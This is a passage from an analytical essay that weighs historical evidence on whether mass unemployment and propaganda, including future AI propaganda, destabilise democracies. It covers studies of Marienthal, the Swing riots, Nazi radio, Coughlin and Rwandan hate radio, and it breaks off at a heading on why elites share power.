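Ordinary chatbot use may improve the accuracy of people's beliefs more than deliberate debunking does, because people already ask chatbots factual questions. Political questions made up 5% to 18% of queries in two collections of chatbot conversations that Bode and Groome describe. In a separate audit, chatbot answers about when, where and how to vote were mostly 92% to 95% accurate. The models did consistently worse on questions in Spanish.

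## Does mass job loss destabilise governments?

If AI propaganda by itself moves an electorate by only a point or two, job loss must cause most of the damage for the five-step argument to hold. Two theories make opposite predictions about how people respond politically to losing their jobs. The first is that they become more likely to rebel because they have less to lose, and the second is that they withdraw from politics because they lose contacts and confidence as well as pay.

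### Withdrawal

The classic evidence for withdrawal comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village where newspaper reading and party membership fell after the textile factory closed. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published their study of the village in 1933. When their team visited in the winter of 1931–32, about three-quarters of the 478 families had no one in work. Loans from the workers' library had fallen by about half in two years, even though it had stopped charging for them. Most of the men the researchers watched walking down the main street stopped at least three times on the way.

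Villagers often directed their anger at one another. They made roughly three times as many anonymous reports as before that a neighbour was working while drawing benefits, and most were unfounded. The researchers classed about seven families in ten as resigned, meaning they kept their homes and children in order but no longer made plans.

Marienthal was a single village with one main employer, and the researchers had no similar village with a working factory to compare it with. People who have left their unions and parties are unlikely to overthrow a government, but they are poorly placed to stop a government from abolishing democracy. Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss shut down Austria's parliament in March 1933, and when armed Social Democrats resisted in February 1934, they lost within days.

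### Unemployment and insurgency

Economists call the rival theory the opportunity-cost theory because it focuses on the wages a rebel gives up. Suppose *N* people might rebel, and each has a wage above which they would rather work. If *F*(*w*) is the share who prefer work at wage *w*, the number of rebels is *N*(1 − *F*(*w*)). With 1,000 potential rebels, of whom 90% prefer work, 100 fight. If wages fall and only 80% still prefer work, 200 fight, so the number of rebels doubles when a tenth of the group changes its mind.

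Governments have spent a lot of aid money on this theory, creating jobs in war zones to keep young men out of insurgencies. It assumes that people can't hold a job and fight at the same time, and that insurgents are short of recruits. Its main prediction is that insurgents attack government forces and their allies more often when local unemployment is higher. Berman, Callen and colleagues (2011), in *Do working men rebel?*, tested this in Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines by comparing each district or province with itself over time.

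In all three countries, attacks tended to fall when unemployment rose. The evidence is fairly weak for Afghanistan and Iraq taken separately, but three negative results would be very surprising if the true relationship were positive. Unemployment had no clear relationship with attacks that killed civilians.

Berman and colleagues suggest that poor people sell information about insurgents more cheaply, so the government's money buys more of it. They don't conclude that joblessness makes people peaceful. Checkpoints and blast walls could also produce the pattern, since they prevent attacks but stop goods and workers from moving. Either explanation would fit another of their findings, that in crowded parts of Iraq and the Philippines, a larger share of attacks killed civilians when unemployment was high. Insurgents generally try to avoid killing civilians, so they were probably finding it harder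 to operate.

Berman and colleagues also cite studies that found the opposite, in which falling crop prices increased violence in rural Colombia and economic shocks led poor Brazilians to invade large estates. The safest conclusion is that joblessness can push some people towards violence, but that other forces, including government action, can outweigh it. The three countries Berman and colleagues studied were already at war, so the results are better evidence about what keeps an insurgency going than about what might start one in a peaceful country.

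### Which interwar democracies resisted extremism

The 1930s let us compare many democracies under severe economic stress. *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, 2013) covers 171 elections in 28 countries between 1919 and 1939. The average vote share of anti-system parties, which wanted to replace the political system and not just the government, rose from under 4% before the Depression to a peak of almost 11% afterwards.

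The extreme right gained votes where the economy did badly, but communists did not consistently benefit. The extreme right's gains were reliably linked to weak growth over three years or more, while one bad year made little difference. This suggests that voters will put up with a sharp shock if they expect it to end.

Some countries were much better protected than others:

| Type of country | Rise in the extreme-right vote after 1929 |
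|---|---|
| Democratic before 1914 | Less than 1.5 points |
| Neutral or victorious in the First World War | 2.5 points |
| Defeated in the First World War | More than 8 points |
| No extreme-right members of parliament before the slump | 1.3 points |
| Extreme-right members already in parliament | 7.5 points |

These groups overlap, so we can't tell from the table how much each condition mattered by itself. But a more careful analysis also found that a long democratic history offered protection. In countries that had been democracies before 1914, poor growth had almost no effect on the extreme-right vote. A higher minimum vote for entering parliament also reduced the number of seats extremists won.

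The economy also had a smaller effect on voting than is commonly believed. In a country that already had an extreme-right party, growth had to be about 13 percentage points lower over three years to raise that party's vote by 1.75 points. Even in Germany, most of the extreme right's gains must have had other causes. They totalled 19 to 40 points, depending on which parties are counted, and the slump accounts for only an estimated 5 to 8 of those points.

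de Bromhead and colleagues measured economic growth, not unemployment. In the 1930s this hardly mattered, because output and jobs collapsed together. AI could separate them by putting people out of work while the economy grows. A country in that position would look healthy on the measure that best predicted extremism between the wars, so the study can't tell us how its voters would behave. It does suggest that we should worry more about younger democracies. The Philippines, which restored democracy in 1986 and depends on call centres, looks more exposed than Britain does.

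### Threshing machines and robots

We have to go back another century for a good example of machines displacing workers while production became more efficient. Threshing, or beating grain out of its husks, had provided up to half of English farm labourers' winter income. Horse-driven machines allowed one worker to thresh as much grain as five. From August 1830, labourers burned barns, attacked officials and smashed machines in more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. These became known as the Swing riots, after "Captain Swing", the fictitious name signed on the rioters' threatening letters.

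Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched old newspapers and farm surveys to find out which parishes had threshing machines. About 26% of parishes with machines had riots, compared with 14% of those without. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which could make that comparison misleading, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers mostly grew on lighter soils. Parishes with lighter soils had not had more unrest before 1830, but in 1830–32 they had more machines and more riots. This is good evidence that the machines helped cause the riots.

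The size of the effect is less certain, because the records missed most threshing machines. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had ever appeared in an advertisement for one. The soil method implies about 6.5 extra incidents for every recorded machine, which looks implausibly high given that the average parish had 0.3 incidents. If the records include about one machine in nine, each actual machine led to roughly 0.7 extra incidents.

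England was far from mass unemployment at the time. In figures from 1834, winter unemployment was 7.6% in places with threshing machines and 5.5% in places without them, though many labourers who kept some work still lost much of their winter pay. Yet Caprettini and Voth call the riots the largest wave of unrest in English history. A bad harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed. Still, unrest reached this scale without a fifth of the workforce being idle, and it broke out where a particular group suddenly lost the income that got them through the winter.

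Machines were associated with less rioting where labourers had other ways to support themselves. In parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could move to find work, each machine was associated with only about a third as much rioting. The association was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which poor families used to keep animals. These comparisons are more tentative because they don't use the soil method.

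The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The Duke of Wellington's government fell in November 1830, during the riots, but it fell by losing a vote in Parliament after Wellington refused to consider electoral reform. The riots probably helped persuade Parliament to extend the right to vote in 1832. The political system became slightly more democratic and was far from collapse. An early draft of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that areas with riots adopted new technology more slowly for decades, but the published version does not include this result. If the result is right, unrest can slow the automation that provoked it.

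Industrial robots are a more recent and much milder case. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) covers voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. The researchers estimated each person's exposure from the jobs that similar people had held before robots spread, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how quickly the country was installing robots. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after accounting for attitudes such as hostility to immigrants.

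*We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), an earlier version of this research, supports both theories of what unemployed people do. In it, people more exposed to robots were less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics. The same pressure therefore led to both protest votes and a sense of powerlessness. All 13 countries were still democracies at the end of the period.

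Colantone is somewhat reassured that companies using robots tend to be successful. In an article from Bocconi University, he points out that governments could redistribute the wealth these companies produce, whereas competition from imports had ruined whole industrial districts. But Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, notes the puzzling finding from earlier research that workers displaced by technology have turned to right-wing populists even in countries with generous benefits. A possible reason is that benefits replace a lost wage but not the status and purpose that came with the job.

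### What fear of job loss does

The studies so far concern people whose work was already disappearing, but researchers have also tested whether expecting job loss is enough to damage trust in democracy. In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026), Granulo, Raff and Fuchs ran experiments with about 1,200 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read that AI would replace human workers, and others read that it would create jobs. Those who read about replacement reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to take part in political decisions about AI.

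These results matter for the whole argument because the messages reduced trust without anyone losing a job. But the experiments compare bad news with good news, so part of the difference in trust may come from the good news raising it. Reading one message in a survey is also very different from living through years of layoffs.

Granulo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Respondents who thought AI destroys more jobs than it creates were less satisfied with democracy. ScienceBlog reports that the answers date from 2021, before ChatGPT, and averaged 3.16 on a five-point scale. That average is only slightly more pessimistic than neutral, so the public may not have made up its mind yet.

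Other surveys find divided opinion. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* sorts people by how they think AI affects the economy. About 37.5% thought it would replace workers' skills, reduce jobs and wages, and benefit only companies, while 33.5% thought it would complement workers' skills and benefit consumers too. Most of the rest were sceptical or unsure. The pessimists tended to favour taxing and regulating AI and restricting immigration, all of which they can pursue by voting. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* describes public opinion as unsettled and says people's answers depend partly on how surveys frame the question.

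Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, where he also works. People who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to see the system as "rigged". The link was strongest among people who value their work for its purpose, company or status rather than mainly for the pay. About three-quarters of the workers surveyed fit that description, and they were spread fairly evenly across incomes and occupations. The survey doesn't show that fear of AI causes the distrust, because people who are gloomy about everything would also produce this pattern.

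### The attacks of 2026

A few people have already turned to violence over AI. On 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre in his district. A note under the doormat read "No Data Centers". Four days later, according to prosecutors, a 20-year-old man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. He was reportedly carrying a list of the names and addresses of AI executives and investors.

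Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism at the Royal Military College of Canada, proposed a framework for understanding this violence in April 2026. He argues that his field has concentrated on how terrorists might use AI and has neglected the ways AI might give people reasons for violence. He groups those reasons into three domains:

- **Economic order:** people lose their jobs while a few companies get rich, and towns near data centres face higher electricity prices and pressure on their water supply.
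- **State and institutional power:** governments fail to control AI, use it to watch or kill people, or let companies take risks that could end in human extinction.
- **Social and personal fabric:** AI weakens communities and people's sense of who they are, or directly harms someone, as when a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager.

He thinks two things make these grievances more dangerous. The first, which he calls the accountability gap, is that AI often harms people without anyone having clearly decided to harm them, so they may direct their anger at whoever is visible, such as a chief executive or a councillor. The second is that AI may change people's lives faster than courts, regulators and welfare systems can respond. People may then conclude that peaceful complaint is useless, and he considers that belief the most consistent precondition for political violence.

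The accountability gap could also have the opposite effect. Research on political violence suggests that people are more likely to act when they have someone specific to blame, so harm that no one obviously caused might leave them frustrated but passive. That could depend on whether anyone gives them a culprit. Propaganda can provide one, so this is one of the more plausible ways that mass unemployment and propaganda could interact.

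Veilleux-Lepage acknowledges that hundreds of millions of people have these grievances, while fewer than a handful of alleged attackers have acted on grievances about AI. He answers that the grievances are necessary for this kind of violence but not sufficient. That is reasonable, but almost everyone with these grievances will never hurt anybody, so the framework can't predict how much violence to expect.

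This is also the main problem with the label "anti-tech extremism", which critics say covers people who have done nothing illegal. It could describe a bomber, a union that opposes automation, or residents who object to a data centre at a planning meeting. Most opposition to data centres is lawful, and it works. The monitoring group Data Center Watch counted $98 billion of projects that opponents helped to block or delay between March and June 2025.

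Veilleux-Lepage warns that treating such people as extremists would probably radicalise some of them. But he also advises counterterrorism officials to track talk of displacement, accountability and lost status, which trade unionists ordinarily discuss. Suppose 100 million people share these grievances and 100 of them are planning violence. A warning sign that identified 99% of the plotters and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would pick out about a million people, of whom only 99 would be plotters.

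### Attacks without unemployment

American unemployment was low when all this happened, and losing a job to AI doesn't seem to have been the motive in either case. The man accused of attacking Altman's home had written that the race to build AI would probably lead to human extinction. The Indianapolis dispute was about a data centre. A third case from the same month sounds closer to the five-step argument, but it was about low pay rather than job loss. Federal prosecutors say a warehouse worker in California set fire to a distribution centre, causing about $500 million of damage, after complaining that he couldn't live on his wages.

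Violence over AI can therefore occur even when unemployment is low. But it wouldn't necessarily grow in proportion if unemployment rose to 20%, because extinction fears and local disputes over data centres might lead to about the same number of attacks whatever happens to jobs.

People might be more likely to organise resistance when they expect to lose their jobs than after they have lost them. People still working have money, colleagues and something to defend. In Marienthal, many of the unemployed had lost the energy for politics by the time the researchers arrived. If this is right, the most turbulent period could come early, when millions of people think they will be next. One reason for doubt is that people in the experiments who read about AI replacing workers became less willing to get involved in decisions about it. Nobody has measured the same people's politics from when they first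 feared losing their jobs through to long-term unemployment.

Public sympathy for violent attackers would be a warning sign, even though a handful of attackers can't bring down a government. After a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024, an Emerson College poll found that 41% of voters aged 18 to 29 considered the killing at least somewhat acceptable. Approving of a killing in a survey is very different from joining a violent movement, but the result suggests that the public might not unite in condemning an attack on an unpopular executive.

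### Votes, riots and regime change

Economic distress and automation have fairly often changed how people vote. They have sometimes caused riots, particularly where workers lost their income suddenly and had no other way to earn a living. The evidence that they bring down political systems is much weaker, and most of the studies above don't test this. An extremist party can gain ten percentage points of the vote without getting close to power, and a government can survive thousands of riots if the army obeys it.

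Several democracies have recently lived through mass unemployment. The rate stayed above 20% in Spain from 2011 to 2015 and in Greece from 2012 to 2017. In Greece, the socialist party Pasok fell from 44% of the vote in 2009 to less than 5% in January 2015, and the neo-Nazi party Golden Dawn entered parliament. There were large protests and some deadly violence, but every government took and left office by constitutional means. South Africa has had unemployment above 20% for most of this century, and riots in July 2021 killed more than 350 people. When the African National Congress lost its majority in 2024, it shared power.

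These cases are strong evidence that unemployment of 20% does not automatically destroy a democracy, but they are imperfect models of AI job loss. South Africa's unemployment built up over decades, so people had time to adapt. People in Greece and Spain could hope that their economies would recover, and the European Union lent both countries money. Hundreds of thousands of Greeks also moved abroad to find work, much as English farm labourers could move to the mill towns. If AI cut hiring in every rich country at once, people who lost their jobs would have far fewer places to go.

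## What happened when economic crisis and mass propaganda came together in the past?

Germany in the early 1930s is the usual example of joblessness and propaganda destroying a democracy together. By 1933 about a third of the German workforce was unemployed, and the Nazis had spent years blaming the slump on Jews and the republic. But unemployment and propaganda can both be present when a democracy collapses without making each other worse. To find out whether they did, we would want to compare places that had neither, only one, or both. Economists have come fairly close to doing this within Germany, and have studied parts of the question in the United States and Africa.

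### How the German unemployed voted

Job loss and Nazi propaganda did not simply combine to make the unemployed the keenest Nazi voters. King, Rosen and colleagues (2008), in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, combined election results with census data for 681 districts covering almost the whole country. They estimate that the unemployed, about 18% of voters in July 1932, supported the Nazis less than the average voter did. Unemployed people who turned against the government mostly voted Communist, though in Protestant areas some chose the Social Democrats.

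The Nazis did best among a group that King and colleagues call the working poor, such as shopkeepers, artisans, small farmers, domestic servants and people who worked for their relatives. The slump cut their incomes, often severely, but few of them risked unemployment, so better unemployment benefits would not have helped them. Many still had private property, which the Communists wanted to abolish and the Nazis promised to protect.

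Religion mattered at least as much as work. About 44% of Protestants voted Nazi, compared with 16% of Catholics. The Catholic Church discouraged its members from voting for Hitler and had close ties to a rival party and to local welfare programmes. Farm workers and servants supported the Nazis less than average in many Catholic areas, but more in Protestant areas.

These are estimates, because German ballots were secret. Sometimes simple arithmetic narrows the possibilities. If 900 of a district's 1,000 voters chose the Nazis and 200 of the voters were unemployed, at least 100 unemployed people must have voted Nazi. Most districts were far less lopsided, so the estimates rely on a statistical model that infers 30 unknown numbers from 11 known ones. Some of the results are hard to believe, such as the estimate that more than 90% of self-employed people in Protestant areas with high unemployment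 voted Nazi in July 1932. The general finding that the unemployed leaned Communist is more trustworthy, because earlier researchers using other methods had also found this.

Job loss still helped to destroy the republic. After the July 1932 election, Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats in parliament, so the democratic parties could not form a majority without one of them. The Nazis and Communists hated each other and blamed different people for the slump. Voters with incompatible grievances can make a country ungovernable without joining the same movement, so AI propaganda could do harm even if it told every audience a different story. In Germany, though, it took a single well-organised party to seize power afterwards.

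### Radio against the Nazis, then for them

German radio began in the 1920s as a source of concerts, lectures and weather reports. In 1929 the government started using it for political news that favoured the republic, and it kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. Nazi politicians made four radio appearances in the ten years before Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. In the next five weeks they made 28, and Hitler alone spoke 16 times.

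*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) is based on this sudden reversal. It uses the location and power of transmitters to calculate how well each of more than 900 districts could receive radio, then compares the growth of the Nazi vote in districts with good and bad reception. Reception had no effect on the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio was still apolitical, which makes it more likely that the later differences came from the broadcasts.

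| Election | Whom radio favoured | Actual Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | The government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | The Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% |

Broadcasts that defended democracy therefore worked during a severe slump, and they seem to have worked better than the Nazi ones. Adena and colleagues estimate that the pro-democracy broadcasts of 1930 changed the behaviour of about 37% of their audience, and the Nazi broadcasts of 1933 about 10%. The comparison is rough because both figures assume that four voters listened to each registered radio, and because the Nazis had only five weeks and were mainly trying to reach poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. Talking people out of voting for a party is also easier than talking them into voting for one.

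The Nazis grew from under 3% of the vote in 1928 to 37% in July 1932 with almost no access to radio, so radio can't explain how they got close to power. They relied on rallies, posters and newspapers, and gained control of radio only by taking office. Their vote fell to 33% that November, but Hitler still became chancellor because conservative politicians around President Hindenburg thought they could control him.

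Radio may have mattered once Hitler controlled it. The Nazis and their nationalist allies won almost 52% of the vote in March 1933. Without the 2.9 points from radio, they would have had about 49%. But the government had arrested Communist leaders and was using violence against its opponents, so it would probably have kept power even without a majority.

Adena and colleagues also studied the effects of radio after the Nazis had consolidated their rule. People in towns with better reception sent more antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*, and the authorities deported more Jews from those towns, often after ordinary Germans had denounced their neighbours. The effect was strongest in towns that had carried out pogroms during the Black Death, nearly six centuries earlier. In places with little history of antisemitism, the broadcasts reduced both letters and deportations.

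The study found stronger effects in areas where land ownership had been very unequal in 1895, which is some evidence that economic grievances make people more receptive to propaganda. But that inequality is a poor proxy for a sudden loss of jobs.

### A bank failure with a culprit

Germany's banking crisis is the closest thing to a test of how economic crisis and propaganda interact. Danatbank, the country's second-largest bank, collapsed in July 1931 after a big textile company failed to repay its loans. Its manager, Jakob Goldschmidt, was Jewish, and Nazi newspapers blamed him for the whole disaster. Dresdner Bank, where Jews also held senior positions, failed in the same crisis but received far less attention.

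Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, in *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*, studied 209 cities with a total population of nearly 20 million. They counted a city as exposed to Danatbank if the bank had a branch there or local companies depended heavily on it. Before the crash, exposed cities had similar unemployment to the others and showed no sign of shifting towards the Nazis faster. Afterwards, incomes fell by 7.8 percentage points more in exposed cities than in the others. The Nazi vote share also rose by 2.9 points more there between September 1930 and July 1932.

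Danatbank's failure increased the Nazi vote much more in cities with a history of antisemitism. Exposure to the bank added about 1.9 points in cities where antisemitic parties had won no votes before the First World War, and 6 points where they had won some. Measuring antisemitism by past pogroms gives almost the same numbers. Without exposure to Danatbank, the Nazis did not gain significantly more in the antisemitic cities than elsewhere, so the combination added around 4 points beyond the separate effects of the bank failure and antisemitic history.

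Dresdner Bank's failure reduced local incomes by about as much as Danatbank's did, but no surge in Nazi voting followed. Losing money seems to have radicalised people mainly when they had already heard whom to blame. Doerr and colleagues estimate that falling incomes account for no more than a tenth of Danatbank's effect on the vote. That figure probably understates how much hardship mattered, because the only available income data are from 1928 and 1934 and so measure the crisis badly.

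This is evidence for step 3 of the argument, but it has important gaps. Nobody measured how much propaganda each city received. The study compares how receptive people were to a message that was available almost everywhere, so we can't tell what would have happened if the Nazis had produced twice as much. The message also didn't depend entirely on Nazi media. The authorities banned the national Nazi press for much of the crisis, while ordinary newspapers made Goldschmidt notorious. The economic shock was also different from mass job loss. A bank fails on a particular day, with queues in the street and a named person in charge, whereas a gradual fall in hiring has no comparable event or person.

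The total effect was also modest. About 46% of the cities were exposed, so an extra 2.9 points in each adds about 1.3 points across the whole sample, compared with an average Nazi gain of 17 points. The banking crisis must have raised the Nazi vote in unexposed cities too, since the whole economy suffered, but comparing cities can't measure an effect they all shared. Government budget cuts, which I discuss later, also contributed to the Nazi gains.

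### Father Coughlin's America

The United States suffered about as badly as Germany in the Depression, with roughly a quarter of its workforce unemployed in 1933. It also had a demagogue, Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest from suburban Detroit who started out broadcasting sermons and switched to politics as the economy collapsed. According to the Social Security Administration's *Father Charles E. Coughlin*, a third of the nation listened to him at the height of his popularity. In a 1938 Gallup poll, 27.5% of Americans recalled listening regularly before the 1936 election.

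Coughlin supported Franklin Roosevelt at first, then turned on him when the president ignored his economic proposals. By 1936 he was calling Roosevelt a "great betrayer and liar" and backing a new party against him. Two years later he was broadcasting open antisemitism, and his newspaper had reprinted the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery that claims Jews are plotting to rule the world.

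*Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang, 2021) finds that Coughlin's radio broadcasts reduced support for Roosevelt in 1936, especially in places with many Catholics. Wang compared counties where hills blocked the signal with otherwise similar counties where they didn't. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure lowered Roosevelt's vote share by about 2.4 percentage points. Exposure to stations that didn't carry Coughlin had no such effect, so radio ownership alone doesn't explain the result. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, Wang said that Coughlin persuaded about 28% of his listeners to vote against Roosevelt, while an earlier study found a persuasion rate of about 11% for Fox News.

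Cities more exposed to Coughlin in the late 1930s were also more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation. The United States had mass unemployment and an unusually persuasive demagogue, and some of his followers did more than vote. Yet Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states in 1936, and Coughlin's new party got less than 2% of the vote.

One reason is that the votes Roosevelt lost mostly went to people who accepted democracy. Under American rules, a party with a few per cent of the vote wins nothing, so most voters who disliked the president backed the Republicans or stayed at home. Coughlin's influence persisted, and each standard deviation of exposure lowered Roosevelt's 1944 vote share by about 3 points. If exposure had been one standard deviation higher everywhere, Roosevelt might have lost 13 more states and the election to Thomas Dewey, the Republican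 governor of New York, but the republic would have carried on. German voters, by contrast, could choose an anti-democratic party that already had seats in a parliament elected by proportional representation.

The economy also helped. By 1936 American output was growing fast, and unemployment had fallen to about 17%, or about 10% if we count people on government work programmes as employed. Voters could give Roosevelt, whom Coughlin was attacking, some of the credit. In Germany, unemployment was still near its peak when the Nazis made their biggest gains, and governments had repeatedly cut unemployment benefits.

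King and colleagues mention two other explanations. The economist Roger Myerson attributes the different outcomes to defects in Germany's constitution, and the political scientists Sidney Verba and Kay Schlozman found that Americans' faith in individual success seemed to replace more radical politics. American democracy was also much older, and de Bromhead and colleagues found in their cross-country study that a longer democratic history gave strong protection. All these explanations fit the facts, and with one country we can't tell which mattered most.

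Private organisations eventually silenced Coughlin, but too late to explain why democracy survived in 1936. CBS dropped him in 1931, but he bought time on individual stations. In late 1939 the broadcasters' association adopted rules that made it almost impossible for him to buy airtime. In 1942 the government barred his newspaper from the post, and his superiors in the Church told him to choose between politics and the priesthood. According to PBS's *The Father Coughlin Story* (2022), he said long afterwards that his followers would have supported him if he had resisted, but "I didn't have the heart left, for my church had spoken."

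### Mobile phones and protest in Africa

Unlike radio, modern communication technology lets millions of people talk to one another. In a 2020 study, the economists Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei examined how the spread of mobile phones across Africa between 1998 and 2012 affected protests. They divided the continent into squares about 55 kilometres wide and compared phone coverage with the number of protests in each. Because phone companies might have built masts first in places that were already restless, they also used the frequency of lightning, which damages equipment and delays coverage, to help separate the effect of phones from existing unrest.

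Phones made little difference to protest when the economy was doing well, but in downturns, areas with phone coverage had more protests than areas without it. When economic growth fell by about 4 percentage points, protests increased by roughly a tenth to a quarter more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none. Manacorda and Tesei think phones increased protest by spreading news of how bad things were and letting people know that others were going to turn up.

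This is a second piece of evidence that economic trouble and communication interact, and it covers a whole continent rather than one catastrophe. But the study measures phone coverage, not propaganda, and people may have been sharing accurate complaints about rising food prices. Protests are also the least severe of the outcomes considered here, and under a dictator they may be how a country becomes a democracy.

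### Hate radio in Rwanda

Rwanda is the case in which propaganda is most closely associated with mass killing. The world price of coffee, Rwanda's main export, roughly halved in 1989, and a civil war began the next year. In 1993 Hutu extremists with close links to the government launched a radio station, RTLM, which broadcast hatred of the Tutsi minority. During the genocide of April to July 1994, which killed at least half a million people, the station encouraged listeners to kill Tutsis and sometimes broadcast their names and locations.

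The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott published the main estimate of the station's effect in 2014. Like the study of Coughlin, it uses the fact that hills blocked the signal to some villages. He compared how many people were later prosecuted for taking part in the violence across about 1,000 villages with differing reception. He estimated that the broadcasts caused about 10% of overall participation, or some 51,000 perpetrators, and nearly a third of participation in organised militia violence. The militia share was higher partly because broadcasts in one village increased militia violence in the villages around it.

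Other researchers think radio's role has been overstated. In 2007 Scott Straus, a political scientist who had interviewed about 200 convicted perpetrators, concluded that radio could not account for how most of the violence started or why most people joined in. The men he spoke to mainly described local leaders and neighbours recruiting them in person. Gordon Danning later criticised Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, arguing that whether a village could receive a station is weak evidence of how its broadcasts affected people there.

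The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because if radio caused 10% of participation, nine out of ten perpetrators would have taken part without it. A researcher who interviewed 200 perpetrators could easily conclude that radio hardly mattered. Even if the higher estimate is right, propaganda was a minor cause of the genocide compared with the officials, soldiers and militias who organised it.

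Rwanda provides little evidence about how propaganda interacts with economic crisis. The coffee slump came years before RTLM went on the air, and the war was a much more immediate source of fear. The genocide spread so fast partly because extremists used Rwanda's effective local administration, so the case also doesn't fit the picture of a weak state overwhelmed by angry citizens.

### Comparing the cases

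| Case | Economic shock | Medium | Who controlled it | Institutions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1930–32 | Deep slump and bank failures | Rallies and newspapers, opposed by radio | Parties and publishers; the government ran radio | New democracy, ruled by presidential decree from 1930 | Nazis become the largest party |
| Germany, early 1933 | Unemployment near its peak | Radio | The Nazis | Hitler already chancellor | Dictatorship within months |
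| United States, 1930s | Deep slump, then partial recovery | Radio | Private stations that sold Coughlin airtime | Old democracy with two main parties | Democracy survives |
| Africa, 1998–2012 | Ordinary downturns | Mobile phones | Companies, but users chose the messages | Everything from democracy to dictatorship | More protests |
| Rwanda, 1990–94 | Fall in coffee prices, and civil war | Radio | Extremists close to the government | Authoritarian state with strong local control | Genocide |

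The worst outcomes came when extremists controlled both the medium and the state. Broadcasting alone did not bring down a government in any of the five cases in the table. But five cases can't establish a rule, particularly when researchers chose several of them because something terrible happened.

That choice can badly distort our sense of the danger. Imagine that 100 countries go through economic crisis and mass propaganda at the same time, and 10 of them collapse. If historians write in detail about 8 of the collapses but only 5 of the 90 survivals, 8 of the 13 countries we read about will have collapsed, and the collapse rate will look like 62% instead of 10%.

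Many democracies survived the Depression of the 1930s. In Belgium, Léon Degrelle's Rexist party campaigned noisily against corrupt politicians and bankers, and won more than 11% of the vote in 1936. The next year, the democratic parties united behind the prime minister to defeat Degrelle in a by-election, and by 1939 his party's vote had fallen below 5%. In Denmark and Norway, nearly a third of trade union members were out of work at the worst point of the slump, but both countries remained democracies until Germany invaded.

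Doerr and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their sample of German cities includes ones where the Nazis did badly. But the estimates still come from a country whose democracy was already in trouble, and a bank failure might have had no effect on extremist voting in Belgium. The choice of which propagandists to study creates the same problem. Researchers study Coughlin because he was the most popular political broadcaster of his day, so his 28% persuasion rate is a better guide to what an exceptional demagogue can do than to what an average one can.

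Some democracies also collapsed without much help from mass propaganda. In 1930 soldiers overthrew elected governments in Argentina and Brazil as export prices fell.

### How AI differs from radio

The German government could keep the Nazis off the radio because it controlled the few transmitters. Nobody can keep a group from using AI models that anyone can download, so a defence that may have reduced the Nazi vote share by 4 points in 1930 would be much harder to repeat. In this respect AI is more dangerous than radio. But radio became most destructive when one group had a monopoly over it, and with AI the government's defenders would have the same tools as its enemies. AI would be much more like radio if most people got their news from two or three chatbots and a government took control of the companies that run them.

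Personal conversation could also make propaganda either more or less effective than broadcasting. Because German broadcasts gave everyone the same programme, they backfired in places where people had no prejudice to exploit. A chatbot could avoid this by telling each person only what they were ready to hear. But people who hear a broadcast know that millions of others have heard it too, which makes it easier to act together, and a private conversation can't give them that knowledge. Propagandists would have to combine it with something more public, such as a swarm of AI personas or the group chats that people already use to organise protests.

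The unemployed Germans and Americans of the 1930s could hope to work again, and most eventually did. If AI takes jobs permanently, that hope disappears. The findings of de Bromhead and colleagues on long slumps suggest that permanent job loss would be more dangerous than an ordinary recession of the same depth. But if AI made the economy richer, there would also be far more money to spend on the unemployed than Germany had in 1931, when its tax revenue was collapsing and foreign lenders were withdrawing their money.

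It also matters whose incomes fall. The Nazis' strongest supporters were people whose incomes had collapsed but who still had work. AI could create a similar group among freelance translators, illustrators and owners of small accountancy firms, who might keep working for half the money.

Propagandists could easily blame the chief executives of the leading AI companies, who are already far better known than Goldschmidt was before his bank failed. But the Nazis' attacks on Goldschmidt drew on centuries of antisemitism, and his bank's failure won them few extra votes where antisemitism was weak. A campaign against technology executives would have no such history to draw on. The German evidence suggests that blaming the job losses on a minority many people already disliked would be more dangerous.

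## Would advanced AI make governments weaker or stronger?

The German government of 1933 and the Rwandan government of 1994 were able to do terrible things because they were strong enough to organise them. An AI crisis might also leave most people poor and angry but their rulers more secure in power than before, and few people would call that a collapse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* counts both unrest from mass unemployment and AI-enabled authoritarian control as catastrophic risks, but authoritarian control could prevent the unrest.

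### Why elites share power

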